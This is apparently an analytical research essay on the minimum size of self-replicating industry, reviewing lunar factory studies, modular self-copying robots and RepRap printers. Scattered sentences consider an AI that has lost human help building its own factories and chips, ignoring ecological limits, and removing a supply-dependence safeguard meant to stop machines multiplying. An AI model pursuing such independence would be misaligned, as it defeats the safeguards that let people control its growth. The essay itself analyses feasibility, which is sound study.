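A factory that extracted all 84 elements used by American industry would have to process so much soil that it might take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, so the team looked for a much shorter list. It started with the materials the seed needs for its structure, insulation, electronics and magnets. It then added the chemicals needed to produce those materials, the chemicals needed to produce those chemicals, and so on until the list was complete.

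Boron is an example of how the list grew. The factory needs a few kilograms of it to give the silicon in its chips the right electrical properties. Refining boron takes sulfuric acid, purifying it takes chlorine, and recovering the leftover sodium and sulfur takes calcium chloride. The chlorine has to come from a rare mineral, and processing that mineral also takes sulfuric acid. Chemical companies normally make the acid with a catalyst containing platinum or vanadium, but both are scarce on the Moon, so the team substituted iron oxide or powdered ceramic.

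The final list has 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 process chemicals. It has no tin, zinc, or copper, so the factory's wires are made of aluminum instead of copper. The team knew of no significant omissions, but it could not say exactly how the factory would get boron until someone located the Moon's boron.

This was a partial trial of the team's general procedure for closing gaps. The full procedure also checks amounts and speeds, and covers every subsystem in turn. The team found it workable in theory but cumbersome, and never applied it to the whole factory.

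The team did make a rough check of the amounts of chemicals. It assumed that the factory would process 40 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new equipment, or 4,000 tons a year, and considered anything between 10 and 100 kilograms plausible. With less soil the factory would run short of hydrogen, carbon, boron and chlorine, and with more it might not finish in a year. At 40 kilograms, it could obtain more than 100 tons each of aluminum, iron, calcium and magnesium. In *Feasibility* the team calculated that full closure would take 45 kilograms of soil, so 40 may leave the factory slightly short of at least one element.

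Hydrogen is the tightest constraint. Four thousand tons of soil contain about 200 kilograms of it, and the team's list of uses takes up the entire supply:

| Use | Share of the hydrogen |
|---|---|
| Water | 39% |
| Ammonia | 27% |
| Sulfuric acid | 10% |
| Other chemicals | 19% |
| Spills and other losses | 5% |

The factory could therefore lose only ten kilograms of hydrogen a year, and the team acknowledged that a major leak could endanger the whole system. The team suggested mining soil with more hydrogen, accepting a longer replication time or importing a little hydrogen as a vitamin. A factory on Earth would not have this problem because it could get hydrogen from water. The short list of elements would still help there, because each element the industry can do without removes the need for a mine and a refinery.

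The team wrote that proving closure would require calculating the mass of each element in every structure and robot, then showing that the factory's chemistry could supply it all. They judged this beyond the scope of the study. The list is good evidence that the factory's chemistry has no missing step, but weaker evidence that the factory would produce enough of each chemical.

### A million parts

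The team didn't list the seed's parts either. It estimated that even for the simplest systems, a complete list with the manufacturing steps for each part would take tens of thousands of hours of work, compared with about 10,000 hours for the entire summer study.

The team estimated the number of parts in the factory from the weight of an average part. A 100-ton airliner has about 100,000 parts, so its average part weighs about 1 kilogram, and car parts average perhaps half a kilogram. To be cautious, the team assumed an average of only 0.1 kilograms for the lunar factory, so a 100-ton seed would have a million parts. It also assumed an average of 1,000 copies of each kind of part, which meant only about 1,000 kinds. A casting robot could keep a pattern for each kind in a library weighing 100 kilograms.

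The team next checked whether one casting robot could make a million parts in a year. A typical aluminum part would be about 3 centimeters across. If the robot worked on one square meter at a time, and parts filled a tenth of that area, each batch of molds would make 100 parts. The robot would therefore need to complete 10,000 batches a year, which is one every 52 minutes, or about 30 seconds per part. The team considered this feasible because most of the shapes would be simple or would have patterns in the library.

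By this calculation, the volume of work is manageable if the parts are as simple as the team assumed. But the figure of 1,000 kinds of part didn't come from a count. If each kind had only 100 copies on average, there would be 10,000 kinds, and the patterns would weigh one ton. The casting robot could probably handle that too. Designing the 9,000 additional kinds of part and working out how to make each one would be much harder.

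Closure also depends on the few parts that are hard to make, which an average doesn't show. To show that its four processes were versatile enough, the team used a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, springs, gaskets, seals and hoses. It is not obvious how casting metal, spinning basalt and cutting with a laser would make a flexible seal or hose. The list includes bushings but no ball bearings, which *Feasibility* gives as an example of a vitamin part. Plaster casting is accurate to about a tenth of a millimeter on small parts, so any finer accuracy depends on the laser.

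The factory must also be able to make the laser. The team avoided lasers that need rare materials and chose one filled with carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium, which lunar soil can supply in sufficient amounts. An industrial engineer named Nazemetz suggested that an existing laser is accurate enough to finish roughly cut mirrors for a new one, which would remove one of the best-known obstacles. The team conceded that it did not yet know whether the factory could make and assemble all the laser's other parts.

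### How fast it would grow

In the simplest version of the team's growth table, called exponential growth, each 100-ton unit builds one copy of itself a year, so the total doubles annually. In the faster version, called "fast exponential", all the existing units work together on the next one, and each new unit starts helping as soon as it is complete. Two units finish the next one in half a year, and three finish it in a third of a year. The difference is like that between annual and continuous compound interest. At a rate of 100%, annual compounding multiplies the total by 2 each year, while continuous compounding multiplies it by about 2.7.

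| Working years | Calendar years | Output with annual doubling (tons per year) | Output with fast exponential growth (tons per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The difference soon becomes enormous. The team's claim that the factory could match the industrial output of all humanity after 18 years holds only in the last column, and those are working years. In the table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night. The seed's one-year replication time is therefore two calendar years.

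The printed mathematics contains mistakes. The report gives the yearly output of *N* units as 100 log₂ *N* tons, but the table correctly uses 100*N*. For 512 units, the formula gives 900 tons a year instead of 51,200. The formula for fast growth, *T* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, allows one working year to set up the first unit but only half a year for that unit to make a copy, which takes a full year. Adding the missing half-year and shifting the later steps to match delays each result in the last column by one working year.

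A year's delay matters little over two decades. The assumption that any number of machines can share a job perfectly matters more, because some steps, such as waiting several minutes for plaster to set, take a fixed time however many robots are available. Neither column subtracts equipment that wears out. The table is also not evidence for the one-year replication time, since the team assumed that figure before calculating anything else. It does show why NASA was interested. If a factory could copy itself at all, even a small one could become large within decades.

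### The missing few percent

The report's figure of 90% to 96% closure comes from earlier studies of space manufacturing, including one by O'Neill and his colleagues, in which the factories made specific products and did not copy themselves. A self-copying factory has to make its own furnaces and lasers, which a plant that makes solar power satellites does not, so the earlier studies don't establish that it would reach the same percentage. The vitamin parts that make up the remaining 4% to 10% might include electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but difficult to make.

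The team thought it might well be cheaper for a lunar factory with regular deliveries from Earth to stop at 90% or 95% and import the rest. The lunar design nevertheless aimed for 100%, which the team concluded was possible in principle. The team did not claim to have found the smallest system that could do it. It repeated in *Realization*, the section on how to proceed, that the minimum size was unknown, and added that the systems that engineers had studied so far were quite large.

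The team proposed experiments in four phases. In the first, a robot arm would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would then have to do the same, which the team called the "fertility test". In the second, the robot would use additional parts to build other useful objects. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and would have to make every part itself, including those of its own fabrication machines. In the fourth, it would receive only soil and ore. The first two phases would reveal little about closure, because someone else makes the parts, much as in von Neumann's reservoir. Only the fourth would show whether a factory could do everything the lunar design required.

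NASA did not fund the plan. Frosch left in 1981, when the presidency changed hands, and von Tiesenhausen's formal proposal for another study of replication and closure came to nothing. In 1983 Frosch told Freitas that he knew of nobody still working seriously on the subject.

### Who would run the factory

The team concentrated on a fully autonomous factory, partly because this was the harder problem and partly because another chapter covered remote control. It also allowed for human involvement. People on Earth could teleoperate the lunar robots, with the factory's computer relaying their commands, though the factory would then lack information closure. They could also supervise the computer while it handled the routine work, or people could live in the factory and help it reproduce.

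The team estimated that an autonomous factory would need 272 billion bits of computer memory to store a description of the seed and about 16 billion to run it. The larger figure equals 34 gigabytes, less than most new phones hold. More than a third of it describes the surfaces of a million parts, and roughly another third is a map of the landing site. The team thought it had probably overestimated. Its figure for the parts was certainly too high, because it counted each of the million parts separately but expected only about 1,000 different shapes.

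A robot needs more than a description of every part to know what to do when something goes wrong. In the chemical appendix, the plant's own controls handle normal operation and simple faults, while mobile repair robots deal with burst pipes, jammed machinery and explosions. No software in 1980 could have directed robots through such repairs, so teleoperation from Earth was a practical way to begin. An AI able to do this work could replace the human operators. The factory would then also have to make and power the AI's chips, and the team had allowed only 2.2 tons and 37 kilowatts for the factory's central computer.

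## Later designs for self-expanding industry

Unlike the NASA team of 1980, most later designers allowed imports, at least for the first few decades. Imports make the first shipment lighter but do not necessarily make the finished industry smaller.

### The 2004 survey

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Freitas and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, describes every self-replicating system, proposed or built, that was publicly known in 2004 and cites more than 3,200 works, according to Foresight Institute's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines book now free online*. Kinematic machines move and assemble physical parts, unlike programs that copy themselves inside a computer.

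Freitas and Merkle break the design of a self-replicating machine into 137 properties, such as whether each machine copies itself or the factory copies itself as a whole, and whether the system can make anything besides copies. They count more than 10⁷⁰ possible types. Engineers have explored very few of them, so the smallest published design is unlikely to be the smallest possible, though nobody knows how many of the untried types would work.

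The survey also compares mass with replication time for 126 living species and nine artificial systems, some of which exist only on paper. Freitas and Merkle fit a line through the data:

*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ × ∜*M*

Here *t* is the replication time in seconds and *M* is the mass in kilograms, so a system 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long to copy itself. Biologists explain this pattern in animals by the branching networks that carry energy and materials through their bodies. Freitas and Merkle leave open whether machines follow the same rule.

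They describe several artificial designs as close to the line, but the chart covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, so even a large error looks small. For a 100-ton system, the formula gives about ten years, while the NASA team assumed one. For Freitas's interstellar probe, which weighs more than 400 tons, it gives about 15 years, while his design takes 54. The lunar factory also can't confirm the pattern, because its designers chose the replication time.

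In their survey, Freitas and Merkle give no minimum size for an industry. They discuss minimum size for living cells and molecular-scale machines, not for factories that smelt ore and cut metal. They argue that large replicators make poor investments. A machine shop that took between a month and a year to copy itself would need 2 to 20 years to multiply a millionfold, and its owners would have to pay skilled operators throughout while the equipment became obsolete. An AI without investors could accept the delay if its equipment lasted long enough.

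### Beginning with cruder machines

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013), in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, proposed a way to avoid sending a complete factory to the Moon. Philip Metzger, a physicist, and his three coauthors worked at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. Their first shipment could not copy itself, but it would use lunar soil and polar ice to make heavier, cruder machines, which would then make slightly better ones. They compare the early products to machines of the 1700s and expect the industry to catch up with modern technology within a few decades. This growth would be much faster than the industrial revolution because Earth would supply the knowledge, electronics and operators.

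The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tons. It consists of a two-ton power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that assemble the parts. At full capacity, it uses 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of soil into 4 kilograms of parts every hour.

The model then follows the industry through these generations:

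| Generation | Weight compared with equivalent equipment from Earth | What the industry can newly make | Target for electronics made on the Moon | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | None | People, mostly by teleoperation |
| 2 | 2.5 times | The same materials in larger amounts | None | Teleoperation |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | Plastics, rubber, simple electronic components | No set figure | Teleoperation |
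| 3 | 1.5 times | More chemicals, circuit boards | 90% | Teleoperation, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | 1 | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | 95% | Close supervision |
| 5 | 1 | Chips and complete robots | 99% | Loose supervision |
| 6 | 1 | Everything it needs | 100% | Almost none |

The second generation is heavier because the first lunar alloys would be weak, so parts would have to be thicker. To allow for breakdowns, most equipment in the model stays in service for only one generation, usually two years.

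Metzger and colleagues report that if every generation builds as much as it can, the plan requires 41 tons from Earth and ends with up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. If the factories work at half that rate, the plan requires 12 tons from Earth over about 20 years and ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. The slower version needs fewer robots in the early years, when they still have to come from Earth.

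Neither result shows that a 156-ton industry could make everything it needs. The percentages for electronics were targets, and the team did not design factories that would meet them. The model represents most of the later equipment as copies of the first set, adjusted for weight. It sets aside 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for building dust-free laboratories, but the paper contains no design for the chip plant they would house. If that plant and its suppliers weighed 10,000 tons, the slower version could not reach full closure at a weight near 156 tons.

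In the slower version, the industry's mass levels off near 100 tons before the industry reaches full closure. Metzger and colleagues suggest that this supports the NASA figure, which they describe as the mass of a factory just short of full closure. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 1980 NASA team had picked 100 tons as a trial value and was aiming for 100% closure.

### What makes the model grow

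The most important factor in the model is how much the equipment weighs relative to how fast it produces parts. The model assumes that each of the eight printers makes half a kilogram an hour, for a total of 4 kilograms. If they run 70% of the time, they produce about 25 tons a year, so they could make the weight of a complete second-generation set, about 19 tons, in roughly nine months. But commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At those speeds, a generation might have to last ten years, during which equipment would fail and the bill for teleoperators would grow.

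Extra printers help only up to a point, because the industry has to copy the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time takes about six months to print its own weight. (The paper gives three months, which does not match its own inputs.) With the heavier lunar materials, it would take more than a year. The team proposes printing molds and casting most parts in aluminum or iron instead, which brings the plan closer to the 1980 design.

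Ordinary factory machines are much faster than printers. Shubov (2021) estimates in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* that most of them can produce their own weight in product within a few days. But a pipe mill makes only pipe, whereas a printer can make thousands of different shapes. A designer who wants a small industry must therefore choose between a few slow, versatile machines and many fast, specialized ones.

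Small changes also compound from one generation to the next. Metzger and colleagues assume the site has enough sunlight to work 70% of the time, which is possible only on certain peaks near the lunar poles. Reducing this to 40% makes the final industry more than ten times smaller. If the reduction cuts each generation's output to four-sevenths of what it would have been, output after five generations is about sixteen times smaller.

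Faster robots reduce the weight that must be imported from Earth. In the standard case, a robot needs four weeks to assemble an average machine in the first generation and eight weeks in the last. Robots that took three times as long would raise the weight landed from 41 tons to about 83, because Earth would have to send more of them. Robots three times as fast would lower it to about 12. If the plan took another six to eight years, it could use slow robots with no increase in imports.

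### Why small imports become large

Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5% of its weight. If the lunar industry could make everything except electronics, it would have about 95% closure. An industry of 156 tons would then contain roughly 8 tons of imported electronics. At 40,000 tons it would contain about 2,000 tons of them, nearly fifty times the total weight the faster plan lands on the Moon.

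Metzger and colleagues calculate that imports would still grow exponentially if the industry imported only its chips, and they expect even the chips to become too expensive to launch within a few decades. They therefore want to start with low closure but reach 100% before the industry becomes large.

The plan depends on people for longer than the 12-ton figure suggests. Metzger later warned, in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), that the model might be far too simple if nobody was on the Moon to make repairs. Robots at the time could not reliably find and fix faults in other robots. A breakdown might halt work until a replacement arrived from Earth, and the replacement might fail the same way because nobody had found the cause. He preferred to build the industry beside a base with astronauts. Using the cost per ton of the International Space Station,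 he put the industrial equipment at $17 billion to $60 billion, but thought the real cost would be far lower. He cited an estimate of $88 billion for the base, so keeping people there to make repairs might cost more than the equipment.

That paper also restates the faster result as 42 tons growing to 100,000 tons, which it describes as a ratio of "better than 20,000:1". The actual ratio of those figures is about 2,400 to 1, and that of the original figures, 41 and 40,000 tons, is about 1,000 to 1.

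### The same industry on Earth

Metzger agrees that a self-replicating industry would be easier and cheaper to start on Earth than on the Moon, but he argues that industry could not grow even tenfold on the Earth's surface without doing great harm to ecosystems. This is a reason to move a very large industry into space, but it doesn't suggest that a small one would fail on Earth. An AI that built only enough industry to keep itself running might never reach that limit, and one that did not care about ecosystems might ignore it.

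Metzger also argues that an autonomous industry that builds and repairs its own solar cells could survive even if they delivered only slightly more energy than it spent on them. Human societies want power plants that deliver many times the energy spent on building and running them, because the surplus supports everything else. With only a small surplus, the autonomous industry would have little energy for making replacements, so its equipment would have to last a long time.

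### Fewer materials

Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, tries to reach full closure by shortening the list of materials. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, Ellery (2017) looks for something on the Moon that can do each material's job in a machine, even if less well. Iron and steel replace titanium and composites. Electromagnets replace permanent magnets made from rare-earth metals. An alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt replaces copper for carrying electric current, and silicone oils serve as lubricants. Most materials would come from the surface soil, but some metal would have to come from asteroid remains buried beneath it.

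Ellery also replaces computer chips with vacuum tubes, which need only glass, nickel, tungsten and the same iron alloy. Some tubes would form the control circuits, others would turn solar heat into electricity, and a high-power tube would provide the electron beam for printing metal. The factory would therefore not need separate industries to make chips and solar cells.

The vacuum tubes in Ellery's design could control simple machines, but they could not run a large AI. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and used around 150 kilowatts, or about 8 watts per tube. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, contains 80 billion transistors. A version of the chip built with one of ENIAC's tubes in place of each transistor would draw more than 600 gigawatts and still be far slower. An AI that used Ellery's machines would therefore need a separate supply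 of chips to run on.

He argues that such a system is feasible because robots consist largely of motors and electronics. A rover, a robot arm and a 3D printer are different arrangements of motors under electronic control, so a printer that could make motors and electronics could make most of the machines in the factory, including another printer. His model is the RepRap, a 3D printer that can make its own plastic parts. He says it would still need to be able to print metal parts, motors, electronics and a power source.

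By 2017 his group had built motors with printed cores of plastic and iron particles, and a flat motor with a printed frame and coils made by a photographic process. None of the motors was fully printed, and people still assembled them. The group had not printed any electronics, although a circuit with two artificial neurons had steered a small rover around obstacles.

Ellery acknowledges that making the feedstock from lunar soil is harder, but he mainly addresses digging, which excavators can do with more motors and circuits. Refining also requires furnaces, reaction vessels and pipes, and chemical processing may have been the heaviest part of NASA's seed. A printed motor therefore solves an important problem, but much of the factory still has to be designed.

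He estimated that a prototype would take six years and cost $12 million to $15 million, and that a version for the Moon would take another two or three years. This would have put a self-replicating machine on the Moon by about 2027. He reported that he had failed to attract investors, who considered the work too far from the market.

Ellery also predicts that one machine would become 2 million in six years if the replication time were six months. His formula assumes that each machine makes two copies in every cycle, and it adds the totals from 13 successive cycles, which counts surviving machines more than once. Six years contain only 12 cycles, which would leave about 530,000 machines if every one survived. Ellery assumed the six-month replication time, and nobody has measured it on a working machine.

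### A machine shop on Earth

Carl Feynman, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes an automated machine shop on Earth that would make the parts for another machine shop. It would use metal and chips that other companies already sell. This would make it much easier to build than a lunar factory, but would leave most of the supply chain outside the machine.

One reply to the post described a former employer that had been trying to fully automate production for more than a decade. Its robotic machining cells often ran for over six hours without help, but some needed frequent attention, and the company still had to keep people on site. A shop that stops every few hours until a person arrives lacks information closure, even if it can make all its own metal parts.

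A broader objection is that making metal parts is not the main bottleneck. To make the copper wire in a motor, for example, the shop needs equipment that pulls metal through smaller and smaller holes. The plate with the holes has to be very hard, which makes it difficult to cut on a lathe or milling machine, so the shop also needs a machine that erodes metal with electric sparks. It needs insulation for the wire and a furnace for the copper, with a lining that survives the heat. Engineers already know how to do all of this, but someone has to redesign each process to run without people, and then find the small mistakes that make machines unreliable. A badly placed cable, for instance, may bend every time a robot arm moves and eventually break.

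Guesses about how much engineering this would take vary widely. One critic of the proposal suggested 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers. Shubov's factory would import its most complicated machines and keep human operators, but Shubov thinks designing it could take tens or even hundreds of thousands of expert-years. An AI that could do this work might run thousands of copies of itself and finish the drawings quickly. It would still have to build and test the machines, and some faults appear only after months of use.

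Simpler machinery could reduce the work. One oil pump could drive many tools and robots through hydraulic cylinders, so the shop would need fewer precise motors and less power electronics. A film of pressurized oil could also replace ball bearings and the hardened metal they require. But hydraulic machines waste more energy and need seals, pumps and a supply of oil.

### Comparing the starting points

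The designs differ in what they send at the beginning and what they expect to receive later:

| Design | Starting mass | Closure assumed | Imports | Human control | Replication time | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's 1980 lunar factory | 100 tons | 100% | None after landing | None in the main design, teleoperation as an option | One working year, or two calendar years | A paper design |
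| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tons at first, 12 to 41 tons in total | Partial at first, 100% by generation 6 | Robots and electronics, later only chips | Teleoperation, then growing autonomy | Two years per generation, but early generations do not copy themselves | A spreadsheet model, with field tests of excavators and oxygen plants |
| Ellery | – | 100% | None after landing | None in the finished system | Six months | Partly printed motors and a two-neuron circuit |
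| Feynman's machine shop | One machine shop | Partial | Metal and vitamin parts | Automatic operation, though critics expect people to be needed | – | A proposal |

These starting masses measure different things. NASA's 100 tons is a factory that should be able to copy itself as soon as it is set up. In Metzger's plan, the 7.7 tons is a set of tools that cannot copy itself, and the 12 tons is the total delivered to the Moon before the industry can manage alone. The industry itself weighs 156 tons by then, and that is the better figure to compare with NASA's 100 tons. Using the 12 tons instead makes the plan seem to need only an eighth as much equipment.

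The 12 tons also exclude the factories on Earth that made the robots and chips, and the people who operated the machines from a distance. An AI that had lost all human help would need its own factories and its own way to operate the machines. Feynman's shop might be lighter than any of the lunar designs because it also relies on someone else's steel mill and chip factory. Shubov defines "seed mass" as the minimum mass of a factory that can make everything it needs to grow. To calculate it for an industry without imports, a designer would need a complete list of parts and a tested way to make each one, which none of these projects has produced.

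## Machines and factories that have made parts of themselves

Several robots have assembled working copies of themselves. Each built its copy from modules that contained motors or electronics, so people had already done most of the manufacturing. Other machines and factories start from simpler materials, such as plastic filament or iron ore, but need people to assemble the product or run the plant.

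### Robots that assemble their own modules

In 2002 and 2003 Jackrit Suthakorn, working under the engineer Gregory Chirikjian at Johns Hopkins University, built a small robot on treads that could copy itself without help. It has four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. As Freitas and Merkle describe the procedure, someone first lays out a second set of these parts at known places on a surface of 2 by 3 meters. The robot follows painted blue lines to the new right tread, grips it, carries it to the new controller, which sits on a silver spot, and pushes the two together. Magnets and shaped blocks align them. The robot then adds the left tread and the gripper in the same way.

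Making one copy takes 135 seconds. Twenty seconds after it is finished, the new robot switches itself on and drives to the starting point to make another. Suthakorn reported that all the copies could repeat the process, so his design passed the fertility test that NASA's team had proposed in 1980. In more than 20 trials, the robot made a few small gripping errors because a part was out of place.

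The robot in *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) is instead a stack of four identical cubes. Each cube is about 10 centimeters across and, according to Weiss in *Science News*, contains a motor, a microprocessor and electromagnets. It also carries the complete program for replication. The two halves of a cube swivel against each other, so the stack can bend over, put its top cube on the table and add more cubes to it. Because the stack cannot reach over another of its own height, the unfinished copy has to help by bending. Copying takes two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

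The cube robot could replicate only on a table that supplied its electricity, and only while experimenters kept its "feeding stations" stocked with cubes. Hod Lipson, who led the work at Cornell University, regards self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. The university's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), gives his example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space.

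Robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology crawl like inchworms over a lattice of small building blocks, called voxels, and use the same blocks to build structures and other robots. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022) explains that their grippers can handle only plain voxels, voxels that provide control or power, and elbow joints. A robot has to build a new one outward from an anchored base, because the magnetic connections would prevent it from assembling the new robot flat and then lifting it upright. *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, by Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, describes a later design that joins the modules with reversible solder instead.

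An industry that only has to survive may need to repair its machines more than copy them. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) tested repair with bar-shaped robots that weigh 280 grams, lengthen and shorten, and have a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars joined in stages to form a tetrahedron, which then picked up a seventh as a walking stick. The stick made the tetrahedron over 66% faster on a slope. In another experiment, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it with a working one it had found.

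Each repair of this kind uses up a spare module, and the robots could neither fix the broken bar nor make a new one. A person controlled all the physical experiments from a keyboard. The team had built a course with a ledge and an upright obstacle, because the bars folded into a tetrahedron more easily when they could drop off the ledge and lean against the obstacle.

*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these copying experiments. Each module contains two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and ten magnets. One robot was built from three modules and another from five. A person steered each robot toward loose modules with forward, left and right commands, and judged by eye whether the magnets had connected. Once the robot had collected enough modules, these modules folded into the shape of a second robot, and a programmed movement pulled the two robots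 apart.

The team succeeded once with each robot and has not tested whether the copies can make further copies. In that respect the work is less advanced than Suthakorn's, which is more than twenty years older. It is more flexible, since the loose modules did not have to lie in fixed positions and the same module could form two different robots, but a person did the navigating that this flexibility requires.

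### The degree of self-replication

Weiss reports that Chirikjian criticized the Cornell cubes for putting complex parts together in a trivial way. Chirikjian thought it would be harder and more useful to turn simple parts into something complex. The same criticism applies to the four-part robot from his own laboratory, but his group was already trying to use simpler parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a course there in which eight groups of students designed remote-controlled LEGO robots that could build copies of themselves. The rules encouraged students to use as many parts as possible and to keep each part simple.

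Chirikjian and his colleagues turned this idea into a measure, the *degree of self-replication*. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian 2022) defines it as the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of the parts it receives. If the parts differ greatly, Chirikjian recommends using the most complex one. Complexity could mean the number of solid pieces in an object, the work or energy needed to make it, or the length of the computer program needed to produce it.

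Suppose a robot contains 120 solid pieces. Its degree is 120 if it assembles its copy from loose pieces, but 4 if the pieces arrive as four modules of 30. Adding machinery to each module would not change the degree, because the total complexity and the complexity of each module would increase by the same factor.

When the complexity of the whole is the sum of its parts, the degree cannot exceed the number of parts. The Cornell robot therefore has a degree of 4, and the two robots Zhang and colleagues built have degrees of 3 and 5. Suthakorn's robot has a degree of at most 4. Chirikjian suggests that existing robots might reach tens or hundreds, which is too high for these four unless the measure also includes the difficulty of assembly. He argues that it sometimes should, because a gearbox can do things that a pile of gears can't. He thinks a bacterium might have a degree in the millions,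 since it builds itself from small molecules.

An earlier formula, which *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* (2017) attributes to Chirikjian and two colleagues, penalizes complex modules more heavily. The score is the number of parts divided by their average complexity, then multiplied by the ratio of the simplest part's complexity to the most complex part's. The 120 loose pieces still score 120, but the four modules score 4/30, or about 0.13.

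The degree is very different from closure by mass because it uses the most complex part as the standard. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 simple parts for its copy, each with a complexity of 1, and receives one chip with a complexity of 100,000. The total is 110,000, so its degree is 1.1. But if the chip weighs a gram and the machine weighs 100 kilograms, closure by mass is 99.999%. The degree is the better warning for an industry that has to outlast its suppliers, because the machine is useless without the chip. It does not measure how large a chip factory would have to be.

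A system with a high degree of self-replication works with simpler inputs, so it usually has more equipment to copy. For space missions, Chirikjian therefore suggests supplying computers and lasers from outside as vitamin parts. He also considers this safer, because machines that depend on a limited supply cannot keep multiplying once it runs out. An AI would have to remove that safeguard to manage without people.

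The degree also doesn't measure how hard the parts are to find and pick up. Chirikjian measures this difficulty with entropy, which increases with the number of ways the parts might be arranged. If a part is equally likely to lie in any of *k* distinguishable positions and orientations, its entropy is log₂ *k* bits. Three such parts with 1,000 possibilities each have a total entropy of about 30 bits. Parts whose positions and orientations are known exactly have none. Symmetry makes the task easier. If a square part fits equally well in four orientations, its entropy falls by 2 bits.

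Suthakorn's fixed positions and painted lines kept the entropy close to zero. Zhang and colleagues raised it by scattering the modules, but had a person find them. A robot that had to sort through a scrapyard for usable motors would face far more disorder than either system did.

### From modules to materials

The review *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* reports that finer modules are usually harder to assemble, and that someone normally has to supply the building blocks. Lee and Chirikjian (2007) built a robot that assembles six subsystems that are simpler than the modules in most earlier work. In 2017, Will Langford and colleagues proposed making all the parts of a self-replicating machine from thirteen basic types, which *More Recent Developments* groups into structure, flexible joints, electronics and actuation. Having only thirteen types would make parts easier to stock,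 but each type would still need a factory to make it.

The University of Bath began the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a cheap 3D printer that could make most of its own components, and hundreds of people have since contributed to its free designs. The printer, which Ellery took as his model, melts plastic filament and builds up each part in layers, so it does not need the molds that NASA's lunar factory would have used.

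Early RepRap models could make roughly half of their own parts, according to estimates that exclude nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Counting fasteners can lower the share considerably. For example, a printer with 100 printed parts, 100 bought parts and 400 fasteners would be 50% self-made if fasteners were excluded and 17% if they were included.

A later model, the RepRap Snappy, can print 73% of its parts by volume. Printed toothed racks and gears replace the usual belts and bearings, and many of the printed pieces snap together. The printed share is lower by mass, because the bought parts include metal, which is much denser than plastic. If the bought parts were on average three times as dense as the printed ones, the printer could print only about 47% of itself by mass.

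Joining small pieces also allows a printer to be copied at full size. *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* points out that a printer can make only parts that fit inside it. Unless something assembles those parts into a larger machine, each generation has to be smaller than the last.

People do this assembly for the RepRap, and they also wire the machine and calibrate it so that its parts come out the right size. They buy the motors, electronics, power supply and heated nozzle, and a factory elsewhere makes the filament. *More Recent Developments* notes that around 2020 no printer could generally produce a complete robot unaided. A robot arm might take over the assembly, but the combined system would still need motors and chips from outside. The RepRap also scores poorly on Chirikjian's stricter version of the measure. Its filament is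 simple, but someone has to supply a finished microcontroller.

Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) tried to include some of the missing parts. They proposed a network of tools and processes that could make all or most of its own components. Their experiments produced an electric motor made largely from raw materials, several basic manufacturing tools, and a manipulator that could assemble modules of the type it was built from. But these experiments were separate, and they did not show a machine making its own motors, installing them in a copy and then letting the copy do the same.

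### River Rouge

Ford's River Rouge complex started from much rawer materials than any of these machines. The site covered 1,100 acres and, according to Freitas and Merkle, had 100 miles of railroad to move materials between its plants. At its peak, around 1930, it employed roughly 100,000 people.

Freitas and Merkle may exaggerate how complete the supply chain was. They write that rubber came straight from Ford's plantations in Brazil, but Ford founded those plantations only in the late 1920s, and leaf disease kept their output very small, so the company kept buying nearly all of its rubber. It also bought many of its machine tools from specialist makers. Tires made up little of the car's weight, but the plant could not have finished any cars without imported rubber.

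Ford's River Rouge plant is good evidence that one organization can connect mines, furnaces, glassworks and assembly lines closely enough to turn ore into a complicated machine. Ford built it to make thousands of cars a day, so its size is a poor guide to the minimum. A modern equivalent would need more industries, since cars now contain many chips. It would also need robots to do all the work of the Rouge's 100,000 employees, including maintaining the plant.

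### Robots that build robots

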